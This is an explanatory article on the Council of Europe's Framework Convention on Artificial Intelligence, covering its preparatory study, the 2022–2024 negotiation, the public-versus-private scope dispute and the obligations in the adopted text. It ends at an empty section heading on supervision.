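# The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence: negotiation, adoption in May 2024 and signature

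## How the Council of Europe came to negotiate an AI treaty, 2019 to 2022

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is an international treaty that commits states to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states based in Strasbourg, adopted it through its Committee of Ministers on 17 May 2024. Officials from those states, the European Union and eleven countries outside the organisation had negotiated the text for two years, after more than two years of preparatory study.

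The Council of Europe accurately announced the text as the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" of its kind. Governments had already agreed on principles for AI at the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, in 2019 and at UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, in 2021. Those texts are recommendations, so a state that ignores them breaks no law. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed two months before the treaty's adoption, is binding, but it is the legislation of one bloc. Countries outside Europe can sign the treaty, as Davies (2024) pointed out in *Council of Europe adopts first binding international AI treaty*. Some older treaties also touch on AI. For example, Convention 108+, the revised version of the Council of Europe's data protection convention, has provisions on automated decisions. But the 2024 treaty is the first with AI as its subject. It is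 a legally binding type of instrument, although no state was bound by it on the day it was adopted.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its best-known work is the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state has joined and which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. The Council of Europe is not part of the European Union, although two EU institutions, the European Council and the Council of the European Union, have almost the same name. Its members include all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine.

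The EU can pass a regulation that applies directly in every member country, including those that did not vote for it, whereas the Council of Europe drafts treaties that each state chooses whether to join. According to the Council of Europe, its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, consists of the member states' foreign ministers. They hold a ministerial session once a year, and their deputies handle business in between. The Committee decides whether to start work on a treaty, gives a committee of national officials its instructions and adopts the result. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion on the draft.

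Adopting a treaty only fixes its wording. A state that signs it declares support for the text and, usually, an intention to seek approval at home. The state becomes a Party with legal obligations only once it has ratified the treaty, giving formal consent under its own constitutional procedure, and the treaty is in force. The AI treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Stoyanova, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), the first official study of the idea of an AI treaty, noted that a government may vote for a convention and sign it without ever ratifying it, and that no one can force it to ratify sooner.

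The largest AI developers are mostly outside Europe. The main reason to negotiate a treaty through the Council of Europe anyway was that countries outside the organisation had joined its earlier treaties. By the end of 2021, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime had 66 Parties and the data protection convention had 55, including many non-members.

### From Helsinki to the feasibility study

The treaty goes back to a session of the Committee of Ministers in Helsinki on 17 May 2019, five years to the day before its adoption. Until then the Council of Europe had dealt with AI through non-binding texts, including an ethical charter for AI in the courts and a declaration on manipulation by algorithms. In Helsinki the ministers told their deputies to examine "the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI. The instruction was modest. It is a single item in the Council of Europe's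 *A shared responsibility for democratic security in Europe* (2019), and in the same paragraph the ministers said they expected to work through recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct, with other instruments only "if required". *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), an account of the negotiation that draws on interviews with people involved, puts the session in July 2019, but the decision itself is dated May.

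On 11 September 2019 the deputies set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) for a little over two years. It was to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what one might contain, but it had no authority to negotiate. The budget in the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019) provides for only two three-day plenary meetings a year, at €80,000 a year, and a secretariat of one and a half posts.

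CAHAI adopted its feasibility study in December 2020, at an online meeting of more than 200 members, participants and observers. Its members had weighed several options. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would be the strongest possible affirmation of rights in relation to AI, but it would be poorly suited to specific requirements, bind only the states that ratified it, and send more cases to a court that already had too many. Updating Convention 108+ would make use of existing national data protection authorities, but that convention covers only personal data, and states had finished revising it as recently as 2018. A recommendation would be quick to agree and easy to amend. CAHAI thought non-binding texts were a useful supplement, but held that self-regulation could not replace states' existing duties under human rights law.

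The remaining option was a new treaty. CAHAI concluded that the best arrangement was a binding instrument of general principles, with further instruments, binding or not, for particular sectors. It described the central instrument as "a convention or framework convention". Hoxtell reads the study as a case for a framework convention, but the study does not choose between the two.

### What a framework convention is, and what it gives up

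A framework convention is as binding on its Parties under international law as an ordinary convention, but it sets out broad principles and general duties where an ordinary convention typically creates specific rights and obligations. Each state has wide discretion over how to carry out those duties and principles.

Individuals cannot rely directly on a framework convention as they sometimes can on an ordinary one. Suppose an automated system refuses someone a welfare benefit. An ordinary convention could give that person a right to have a human review the decision, and in countries where ratified treaties form part of domestic law, the person might rely on that right in court. Under a framework convention, the state promises to ensure that people have such protection, but the applicant cannot invoke the promise. As CAHAI put it, ratification alone "would not suffice", and the state would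 have to legislate first. Stoyanova compares the AI treaty with Convention 108+, whose Article 9 sets out the rights of people whose data is processed; the AI treaty has no such provision. Framework conventions are also the exception among Council of Europe treaties, so this form was not simply the default.

CAHAI gave three reasons for caution about a detailed convention. Detailed legal obligations for AI might be premature, states might refuse to sign or ratify an overly prescriptive text, and rigid rules could hold back research and new products, some of which might save lives. Stoyanova treats these reasons as the advantages of the framework form.

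These arguments are not equally strong. The worry about prematurity is plausible for a committee writing in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The worry about participation is a forecast of how governments would behave, and it turned out to shape most of what followed. The argument about innovation applies to any bad rules, including national ones, and is little help in deciding which form a treaty should take. CAHAI gave the opposing case in the next paragraph of its study. It said that concrete international rules would give states and companies legal certainty and individuals strong protection, and that an ordinary convention could meet the same worries if its drafters kept the rights and obligations from becoming too detailed.

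Another argument for starting with a general treaty was that states could add detail later. They had done so with the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, a framework treaty in all but name, by adding protocols on subjects such as human cloning. CAHAI thought this method could suit AI particularly well, but noted that every protocol needs its own round of ratifications and that a treaty with several protocols is harder to comply with. Stoyanova disputes that abstract wording has to mean weak obligations, since the Parties must read the principles together with human rights law. That still leaves much to later interpretation.

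### The consultation and the "possible elements" paper

CAHAI opened a public consultation on 30 March 2021, according to *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI*. The consultation drew 260 responses. Hoxtell reports that respondents broadly supported a binding instrument but disagreed about whether it should regulate private companies directly and how strong its monitoring should be. A smaller number, mostly from business and the technical community, feared that uniform rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology, and some of them preferred voluntary self-regulation.

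At its last plenary meeting, from 30 November to 2 December 2021, CAHAI adopted the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021). According to ALLAI's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on AI* (2024), the decision that a binding instrument was necessary was unanimous. ALLAI, a civil society organisation, was an observer, and its Catelijne Muller had advised the committee.

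The paper is worth a close look, because in it national officials agreed on something a good deal more concrete than the idea of a framework convention suggests. They recommended:

- one set of rules for public bodies and private companies alike;
- a method for sorting AI systems into risk classes, with the possibility of a ban or moratorium on those posing an unacceptable risk, and with social scoring and biometric mass surveillance as candidates;
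- a right to human review of decisions that public authorities take with AI, subject to exceptions;
- protection for whistle-blowers, and independent national supervisors with proper resources.

CAHAI said it would "tend to favour" a combination, "where feasible and necessary", of rights that people hold directly and obligations on states. The wording is hedged but closer to the ordinary convention. National defence remained outside the proposed treaty because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes it from the organisation's remit, and CAHAI left national security to the negotiators. It also asked the drafters to make it easy for states outside Europe to join, but did not discuss what would happen if wide membership conflicted with its other recommendations.

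### The Committee on Artificial Intelligence

A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the treaty under a mandate that began on 1 January 2022. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021) instructed it to "establish an international negotiation process" and to deliver a legal instrument by 15 November 2023. It missed that date, and the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) gave it until 30 April 2024. Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, a country outside the EU, chaired the committee throughout the negotiation.

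Each of the 46 member states had one vote. The United Kingdom negotiated as a full member because leaving the EU had not affected its membership of the Council of Europe. The EU took part through the European Commission and had no vote of its own, though its 27 countries held a majority of the votes.

Eleven observer states, listed in the Explanatory Report, negotiated without a vote. The Council of Europe (2024) published this report with the treaty as a guide to interpreting it, though not an authoritative one. Five of the states, Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States, have standing observer status at the Council of Europe. The Committee of Ministers admitted the other six, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay, at their own request. ALLAI recalls that all eleven were present from the outset. But *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence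 (CAI)* (2022), a September report by the business group ICC Sweden, lists only six, which suggests that the rest arrived later. The committee's official web page, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, also lists Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana, but the Explanatory Report does not include them among the states that drafted the treaty, so no African state helped write it.

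Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers, from organisations including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Human Rights Watch and the International Chamber of Commerce. They too had no vote, and governments later excluded them from the group that drafted the text.

China and India took no part in the talks, which the Committee of Ministers had opened to non-European states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation. Russia was absent from the later talks but was still a member when CAHAI did its early work. Justicia's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) reported that Russian delegates attended the online meeting of July 2020. Russia's membership ended on 16 March 2022, three weeks after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and less than three weeks before the CAI first met.

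That first meeting took place in Rome from 4 to 6 April 2022. On 30 June the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to "proceed speedily" with a binding instrument. Its form was still undecided, as the instruction, quoted in the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), refers to a "'convention'/ 'framework convention'". The Explanatory Report, written later, describes the ministers as ordering a framework convention. But judging by the titles in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the word "Framework" was still in square brackets in the title of the draft that the CAI published in February 2023, and the brackets were gone by the next published draft, in July.

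Schneider circulated a first text, the "zero draft", in the summer of 2022. It covered public and private users of AI, as CAHAI had recommended. The committee considered it at its second meeting, from 21 to 23 September. The Commission attended that meeting without authority to negotiate for the EU. It had asked the member governments for a mandate only on 18 August, and they did not grant it until November.

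## The negotiation and the dispute over private companies, 2022 to March 2024

The European Commission slowed the talks down while it lacked a mandate to negotiate. In August 2022 it told EU governments to stop engaging in them, according to a Euractiv report quoted by the civil liberties group Statewatch in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Hoxtell, who leaves most interviewees unnamed, also heard that Commission officials deliberately held up the CAI until they had authority to negotiate. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a leaked file dated 8 September, fits this account because it contains submissions from seven member states, only two of which, Malta and Sweden, belong to the EU.

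The Commission's difficulty was that governments were still negotiating the EU's AI Act, and a commitment made in the treaty talks in Strasbourg might have contradicted it. In the legal terms of the mandate of 21 November 2022, the treaty might affect "existing and foreseeable future common Union rules".

Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiation to the spring of 2023. That February, a Council of Europe official expected the talks to end in September. By June the committee had cancelled the September plenary and hoped to finish in March or April 2024, as Euractiv reported in *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023). The delay placed the treaty after the AI Act, which the European Parliament passed the same week the talks ended.

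### The closed drafting group

At the September 2022 meeting, the United States proposed that a group of only potential Parties should draft the text, according to ICC Sweden (2023). Civil society groups and companies would see the results at the next plenary.

Accounts differ on how this became the rule. According to the Council of Europe's record of the January 2023 meeting, the CAI had decided on the group in September, and in January it noted some observers' concerns but kept to its decision. Euractiv's anonymous sources, quoted by Statewatch, said that the committee had made no formal decision and that the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded the proposal in the minutes as a decision. The Council of Europe's record is good evidence of the committee's position in January but weaker evidence of what happened in September.

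Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group was faster and let governments, whose positions had been leaking, speak candidly. Euractiv reported that Washington did not want countries' positions to become public. In February 2023 Schneider, as Chair, complained of breaches of confidentiality and said that the rules were "not to curtail transparency". In remarks that Stoyanova reproduces from the official record, he argued that delegates had to be able to take a position without seeing it quoted in public. The secretariat then raised the classification of the committee's documents from "restricted" to "confidential".

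The leaks explain that last step well, but they explain the drafting group less well because the American proposal dates from September 2022, before any of the leaks with a known date. Euractiv reported on the Commission's letter that October, and Statewatch published the zero draft the following January.

Keeping the papers closed was ordinary practice. In 1965 the Parliamentary Assembly asked for the preparatory work on conventions to be made public. The Committee of Ministers refused, but agreed to publish explanatory reports that would leave out who had argued for what. When Stoyanova asked for the AI treaty's papers in 2025, the secretariat replied that they were not publicly accessible. Anyone can compare the drafts to see how the wording changed, but because the papers are closed, most of what is known about each government's position comes from leaks, press reports and interviews.

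Euractiv reported that excluding observers from the drafting went against the Council of Europe's own policy. The excluded groups objected at once. In the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), dated 28 January, they asked the negotiators to use CAHAI's "possible elements" paper as the baseline for any new text. They could still comment on drafts, and a Council of Europe record from June 2023 shows that the drafting group was instructed to take observers' written comments into account. But Hoxtell found that the groups had little time to comment, could not show classified papers to their own members, and often repeated their points aloud in plenary to make sure someone had noted them. Officials insisted that these arguments changed some positions. Hoxtell counts the treaty's requirement for impact assessments among the groups' successes.

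Companies were also excluded from the drafting sessions, but they minded less because they saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. Their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after July 2023.

### How the wording changed

When negotiators argued about "covering" private companies, they were arguing about whether each state would have to make its companies comply.

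The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 30 June, would have required states to apply the treaty to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Statewatch, which published the draft, wrongly described it as limited to the public sector. People would have had a right to human review of AI decisions affecting their rights and a right to know when they were dealing with a machine, although domestic law would have governed how they exercised both. The draft would also have banned certain kinds of social scoring and prohibited public authorities from using biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions.

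In the leaked comments, governments asked for conflicting changes. Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad" and listed 16 provisions as too ambitious, including the right to human review and the bans. Türkiye thought the text too abstract and wanted the detail that CAHAI had already worked out. Switzerland asked for a distinction between the responsibilities of governments and those of companies. According to Statewatch, the British comments stood out because they did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector, but officials had written them between two administrations and labelled them initial views. The file contains no American submission.

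The committee published the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in February. It still covered "public or private actors" and contained both rights. It had one chapter for public authorities and another for services such as health care, housing, employment and finance, whoever provided them. It no longer had the article on banned practices. The Chair and the secretariat had prepared this text before the negotiation began in earnest, and no public document explains why the article was removed.

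The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 7 July 2023, made larger changes. It dropped the phrase "public or private actors". It also dropped the definitions of an AI "provider", "user" and "subject", terms that had let the earlier drafts assign duties to companies and rights to individuals. It replaced the right to human review with a requirement that states ensure people had "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", in line with existing law.

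Deleting the phrase did not exempt companies, because the new Article 4 applied to any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, whoever ran it. The draft also kept the right to know that one is dealing with a machine. Both articles carry an asterisk, which marks them as proposals from the Chair that the committee had not yet discussed, so the July text is evidence only of where the Chair thought governments might agree. But later changes went in the same direction. By December the right to know had become a duty on states to see that people are notified, and Stoyanova, after comparing the published drafts, concludes that the negotiation lowered the concrete level of protection.

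### Opt-in or opt-out

According to Euractiv, the United States had pushed from the first day for a treaty limited to public bodies. At a plenary around the start of June 2023, it proposed treaty language based on that position. Under the proposal, which Euractiv obtained, a state could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" beyond AI used by or on behalf of the state. This opt-in model would leave private companies outside the treaty unless their government brought them in.

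The Commission wanted an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (National Law Review, 2024), the Commission offered to let governments exempt companies only from certain obligations and only for a limited period.

A determined government could have reached nearly the same result under either model, at least for a while. But a state that did nothing would have had no duties regarding companies under the American opt-in proposal, and all of them under the Commission's opt-out. Opting out would also have been politically embarrassing, because a government would have had to put in writing that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. Euractiv noted that the opt-in spared governments this embarrassment.

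The reason American officials gave Hoxtell's interviewers was that President Biden's administration could commit only to what existing law allowed. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, and Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. The administration could accept including government contractors because existing law already covered them. This was a real constraint, but every state would have to legislate to carry out a framework convention. The American position makes most sense if the administration expected that Congress would not.

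Part of the US technology industry wanted the administration to keep opposing binding rules for companies. Three trade groups wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken that accepting such rules would surrender regulatory authority to an unelected European body. (SIIA's description of the letter is wrongly headlined *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*; the groups supported carveouts.) In June 2023, Euractiv listed the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel as supporters of the US position, and later reports add Japan.

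Commission officials told Hoxtell that the treaty had to make clear that companies as well as governments have responsibilities, even if states could choose how to enforce them. An opt-out was also closer to the AI Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog and part of its delegation, argued that a treaty for public bodies alone would contradict the committee's instructions from the Committee of Ministers, which called for a "binding legal instrument of a transversal character" (EDPS, 2024). I think this reads too much into the phrase to settle the matter, since "transversal" means cutting across sectors and the phrase does not mention companies.

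The substantive argument for covering private companies is better. In *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, Hickok and Shattuck (2024) pointed to health care, hiring, credit and insurance, where private firms make many of the decisions that affect people. If the treaty covered only public bodies, a state would have duties when a tax office scored people with an algorithm but not when a bank did.

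Euractiv reported that the secretariat wanted a wide membership, which is enough to explain why it tolerated an opt-in that narrowed the treaty. One anonymous source told Euractiv that the secretariat did so partly because it hoped Washington would pay for outreach, as it does for the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but nothing public confirms that motive.

### Deadlock and compromise

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December contained three versions of Article 3, on the treaty's scope. Option A covered all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, without distinguishing public from private. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and had each state promise "appropriate steps" regarding private companies. Option C covered everyone in principle, but states would have to take "all appropriate measures, including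 legislation" for the public sector and address private risks only "progressively".

None of these versions includes the declaration that the United States had proposed, and the draft does not identify who backed each one. Versions B and C show that negotiators were already working on a compromise, which press accounts of a dispute between two models tend to leave out.

The plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. The law firm Akin reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. It was now largely up to the United States and the European Union to resolve the dispute before the last plenary in March.

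The EU countries had a majority in the committee, but they could not make the United States sign, and they were divided among themselves. Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania preferred a treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few, according to the National Law Review article. Hoxtell's interviews suggest that this choice was easy because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required, so these governments would lose little at home by accepting a weaker text. This reasoning does not apply to people in Council of Europe member states outside the EU, such as Türkiye or Georgia.

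Civil society groups had anticipated this, and some had written to the Chair and the secretariat in July 2023, as ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) recounts. Before the March plenary, about 50 organisations, including Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and the European Broadcasting Union, signed ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*. They demanded that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and that negotiators reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. They wrote that anything less would give companies "a blank check". The Parliamentary Assembly had also long wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

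The negotiators answered that wide participation mattered more. Schneider argued that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", so that states with different legal systems could join. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, gives this argument some support, noting that human rights treaties with more rigid provisions often attract fewer ratifications. But Lamont also warned that the US Senate was unlikely to ratify any major new human rights treaty, so the other states might weaken the text for a country that would never be bound by it.

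The final plenary met in Strasbourg from 11 to 14 March. The drafting group revised the text and the plenary approved it, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024). The treaty would cover public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each state would have to address the risks and declare whether it would apply the treaty's obligations to them or take other measures.

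Hoxtell and the National Law Review article both treat this as a win for the opt-in. They are right on the main point, because no state has to apply the treaty's full obligations to its companies. But it still requires more of states than Washington proposed in June 2023. Each state must make a declaration, a requirement Hoxtell credits to the Commission, and a state that declines to opt in still has a general duty regarding risks from private companies, much as in Option B.

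At the meeting, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions objected to the text and to how the committee had examined it. The EDPS had warned on the opening day that the draft was too general and contained no "red lines", the bans that had very broad support in CAHAI.

### National security and research

The US and the EU seem to have reversed their usual roles on national security. Hoxtell's interviewees recalled that US officials wanted the treaty to cover AI used for national security, and that the EU could not agree.

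The EU's problem was again the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act exempted military uses but did not mention national security. Member governments objected, citing the EU treaty provision that leaves national security to them, and won a broader exemption. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention. Contemporary reports support this part of the explanation. The National Law Review article reports that the Commission demanded exemptions for national security, defence and law enforcement, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the convention's exemptions to the effort to align it with the Act.

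The evidence for the US reasoning comes only from interviews. US officials reportedly argued that, because the treaty would be open to countries worldwide, a government such as China's should not be able to join while exempting its security services. They also argued that states that respect human rights should not use national security as an excuse. The concern about China was weaker than it sounds, since under the July 2023 draft a country that had not taken part in the talks could join only with the unanimous consent of the existing Parties. This rule did not weaken the argument about using national security as an excuse, which applied regardless of who joined.

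The drafts record the dispute but not who took each side. The zero draft excluded national defence and allowed states to restrict individual rights for national security where this was "necessary and proportionate". Japan asked how to separate defence from other uses at the design stage, when the same system may serve both. By December there were four rival clauses on national security. One would have kept security uses within the treaty but let a state restrict particular provisions where its security made this necessary. Another would have let a state exempt such uses entirely if it respected international law and democratic institutions.

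The March text followed the second approach, and the United States gave way. Hoxtell reports that civil society groups regarded the reference to human rights law as a victory. The victory was modest, because human rights law already binds states.

Research was less contentious. The zero draft had applied some of its principles to research, and Sweden asked why only some applied. Civil society groups wanted obligations from the earliest stage, so that nobody could develop a harmful system out of sight. Most governments feared that this would stifle innovation and argued that the harm arises when someone uses a system. The July draft exempted research and development unless the testing or use of a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the negotiators agreed on much the same rule in March.

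## The text adopted on 17 May 2024 and what it requires

The CAI delivered its draft to the Committee of Ministers on 15 March 2024, the day after its last plenary ended. Five days later, the Committee of Ministers asked the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion. Agence Europe noted in *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* that this is a necessary step in making a Council of Europe treaty. The Assembly had about four weeks to give its opinion and used its urgent procedure.

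Its rapporteur, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, had attended CAI plenaries but could not enter the drafting group. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complained that the compromise on private companies had reached the plenary too late for meaningful discussion. She would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, but she thought reopening the negotiation was unrealistic, so she proposed no amendment on that point.

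The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted its opinion on the draft treaty on 18 April by 66 votes to none, with no abstentions, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. In the opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), the Assembly welcomed the treaty but wrote that treating the private sector differently "creates a significant loophole". It asked every member state to close the loophole voluntarily by applying the treaty in full to companies. The unanimous vote is therefore evidence of support for a treaty, but not for its rule on companies.

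Members also proposed eleven amendments, including a reference to human review of AI decisions, protection for whistle-blowers and a narrower exception for national security, but the adopted treaty contains none of them.

The ministers' deputies had the draft on their agenda for 30 April, and Stoyanova dates the Committee's approval to that meeting. The ministers formally adopted the treaty at their 133rd session in Strasbourg on 17 May and chose Vilnius for the signing, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024).

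### What Article 3 covers

The treaty covers activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from planning and design to retirement. The treaty takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, which describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition excludes simpler software that only executes rules written by people.

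Article 3(1)(a) of the Convention requires each Party to apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Explanatory Report defines "public authority" broadly, from supranational bodies down to municipalities, and includes contractors and public procurement. Stoyanova expects disputes over when a company acts on a state's behalf.

For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) gives the state a looser duty. The state must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities in a manner that conforms with the treaty's purpose. It must also declare, when it signs or ratifies, which of two means it will use:

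- applying Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the treaty's substantive duties, to private companies;
- taking "other appropriate measures".

It can amend this declaration at any time, and nothing in the article prevents a government from moving from full application to other measures.

According to the Explanatory Report, addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it, but a state does not necessarily need new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore try to fulfil a binding duty with a voluntary code of conduct for companies. It is unsettled how weak such a code could be. If companies ignored it, the government would struggle to argue that it had addressed the risk, and its existing human rights obligations would apply in any case.

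Article 3 sets no default for a state that does nothing, so the arrangement is not purely an opt-in or an opt-out, though commentators have called it both. Every Party has the general duty, and a Party that filed no declaration would breach the requirement to file one. In practice the arrangement is closer to an opt-in, since the full obligations extend to companies only where a government chooses to apply them. Ævarsdóttir's term "à la carte" is a better description, provided it is understood that every state must choose an option.

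Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish applying the treaty in full to companies from taking "other appropriate measures". One reason is that even full application leaves states a lot of discretion, since the Explanatory Report allows them to implement the treaty partly through guidance and other non-binding measures. The choice still matters because a state that takes "other appropriate measures" does not have to extend the treaty's specific requirements on complaints, notification and risk management to its companies.

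The remaining three paragraphs of Article 3 limit the treaty's scope. Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Ævarsdóttir objected that this is still a blanket exemption despite the reference to obligations in other treaties, and that states do not have to report on their use of it.

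Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the Explanatory Report, however, once a developer makes a system available, its design and development should in principle comply with the treaty too.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence without conditions, following the Council of Europe's Statute. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exclusion, as Ævarsdóttir pointed out, so military uses of AI can still violate that convention.

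### Four cases

Suppose a benefits agency buys software from a firm to score claimants for likely fraud. The whole treaty applies because the agency is a public authority, even if it outsources the work. If the agency stops someone's payments because of the score and this significantly affects their rights, the state must ensure that they can get enough information to contest the decision and complain to a competent authority. If the firm sells the same software to a bank, the bank's use falls under Article 3(1)(b) instead.

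A federal state may be able to limit some of these obligations through the only reservation the treaty permits, which lets it adjust them to its constitutional division of powers. If a regional government runs the agency and the central government cannot make it legislate, the central government only has to recommend the treaty's provisions to the region and encourage it to act on them.

A private employer's hiring tool falls under Article 3(1)(b). The Explanatory Report lists recruitment among the uses of AI that states should examine for risks, so a Party would find it hard to justify doing nothing about it. But protection for rejected applicants could differ greatly between two countries that have both ratified. A government that has chosen full application must ensure that applicants have a way to complain when the tool significantly affects their rights, while one that has chosen other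 measures might rely on its existing discrimination law and a voluntary code for recruiters.

Article 3(2) exempts an intelligence service that uses AI to identify suspected foreign agents, and a contractor that runs the system for it. If the police later use the same system to investigate burglaries, the treaty applies to that use. Cases in between, such as the monitoring of protesters, are difficult. The treaty has no procedure for an outside body to review a government's claim that its national security is at stake. A challenge to the claim must rely on other law, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires any interference with rights to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

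The last case is a company testing an unreleased model. If only its own staff use the model, on invented data, the research exemption applies. If the company tries the model out by screening real job applicants, the testing could interfere with their rights, so the exemption does not apply. Because the company is private, the model then comes only under Article 3(1)(b), and the state's obligations depend on the declaration it has made. A public hospital that tested an unreleased model on its patients would come under the full treaty.

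### What states have to do

Most of the treaty's duties require a Party to "adopt or maintain" measures, scaled to the severity and likelihood of the harm, so a state whose existing laws achieve the result does not have to add anything. Chapter II contains two general duties. Parties must keep AI consistent with existing human rights obligations and seek to prevent it from undermining democratic institutions, the courts and public debate.

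Chapter III sets out seven principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy;
- transparency and oversight;
- accountability and responsibility;
- equality and non-discrimination;
- privacy and data protection;
- reliability;
- safe innovation.

Some of the principles are more demanding than others. Transparency includes measures for identifying AI-generated content, for which the Explanatory Report suggests labels and watermarks. Equality requires states to adopt measures aimed at overcoming inequalities, as well as to respect the ban on discrimination. On safe innovation, the treaty only calls on states to enable supervised environments for testing AI, "as appropriate".

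The Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention treats privacy and non-discrimination only as principles, when other treaties make them individual rights. A framework convention does not have to leave out individual rights. As Ævarsdóttir noted, the Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities refers to them.

Articles 14 and 15 are of most direct use to people affected by AI. Under Article 14, states must ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and, where appropriate, given to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for them to contest decisions made or "substantially informed" by the system, and they must have an effective way to complain. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. The Explanatory Report gives human review,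 before or after the decision, as an example, but the article itself does not mention it.

Each state decides for itself what counts as a significant effect. Stoyanova objects that this creates two tiers of harm, whereas human rights law requires a remedy for minor interferences too, even if the procedure can be simpler. The duty to notify people that they are dealing with a machine is weaker still, since states need only "seek to ensure" notification, "as appropriate for the context". A chatbot on a government website would probably require a notice, according to the Explanatory Report, but a covert police operation would not. Stoyanova notes that people who never learn that a system was involved can hardly challenge it.

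Article 16, on risk management, is more detailed. It requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. These must include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also include consulting the people whose rights are at risk, and testing systems before first use and after significant changes. States can set these requirements by law for whole categories of systems or leave the assessments to those who develop and use the systems.

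The treaty does not ban any use of AI, but Article 16(4) requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could comply with the paragraph even if it concluded that social scoring is compatible with all three, or that something milder than a ban is enough. The Assembly wanted states to set up mechanisms for bans or other limits. That would have been a real change, although each state would still have had considerable say over what to ban.

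### Supervision without a court or fines

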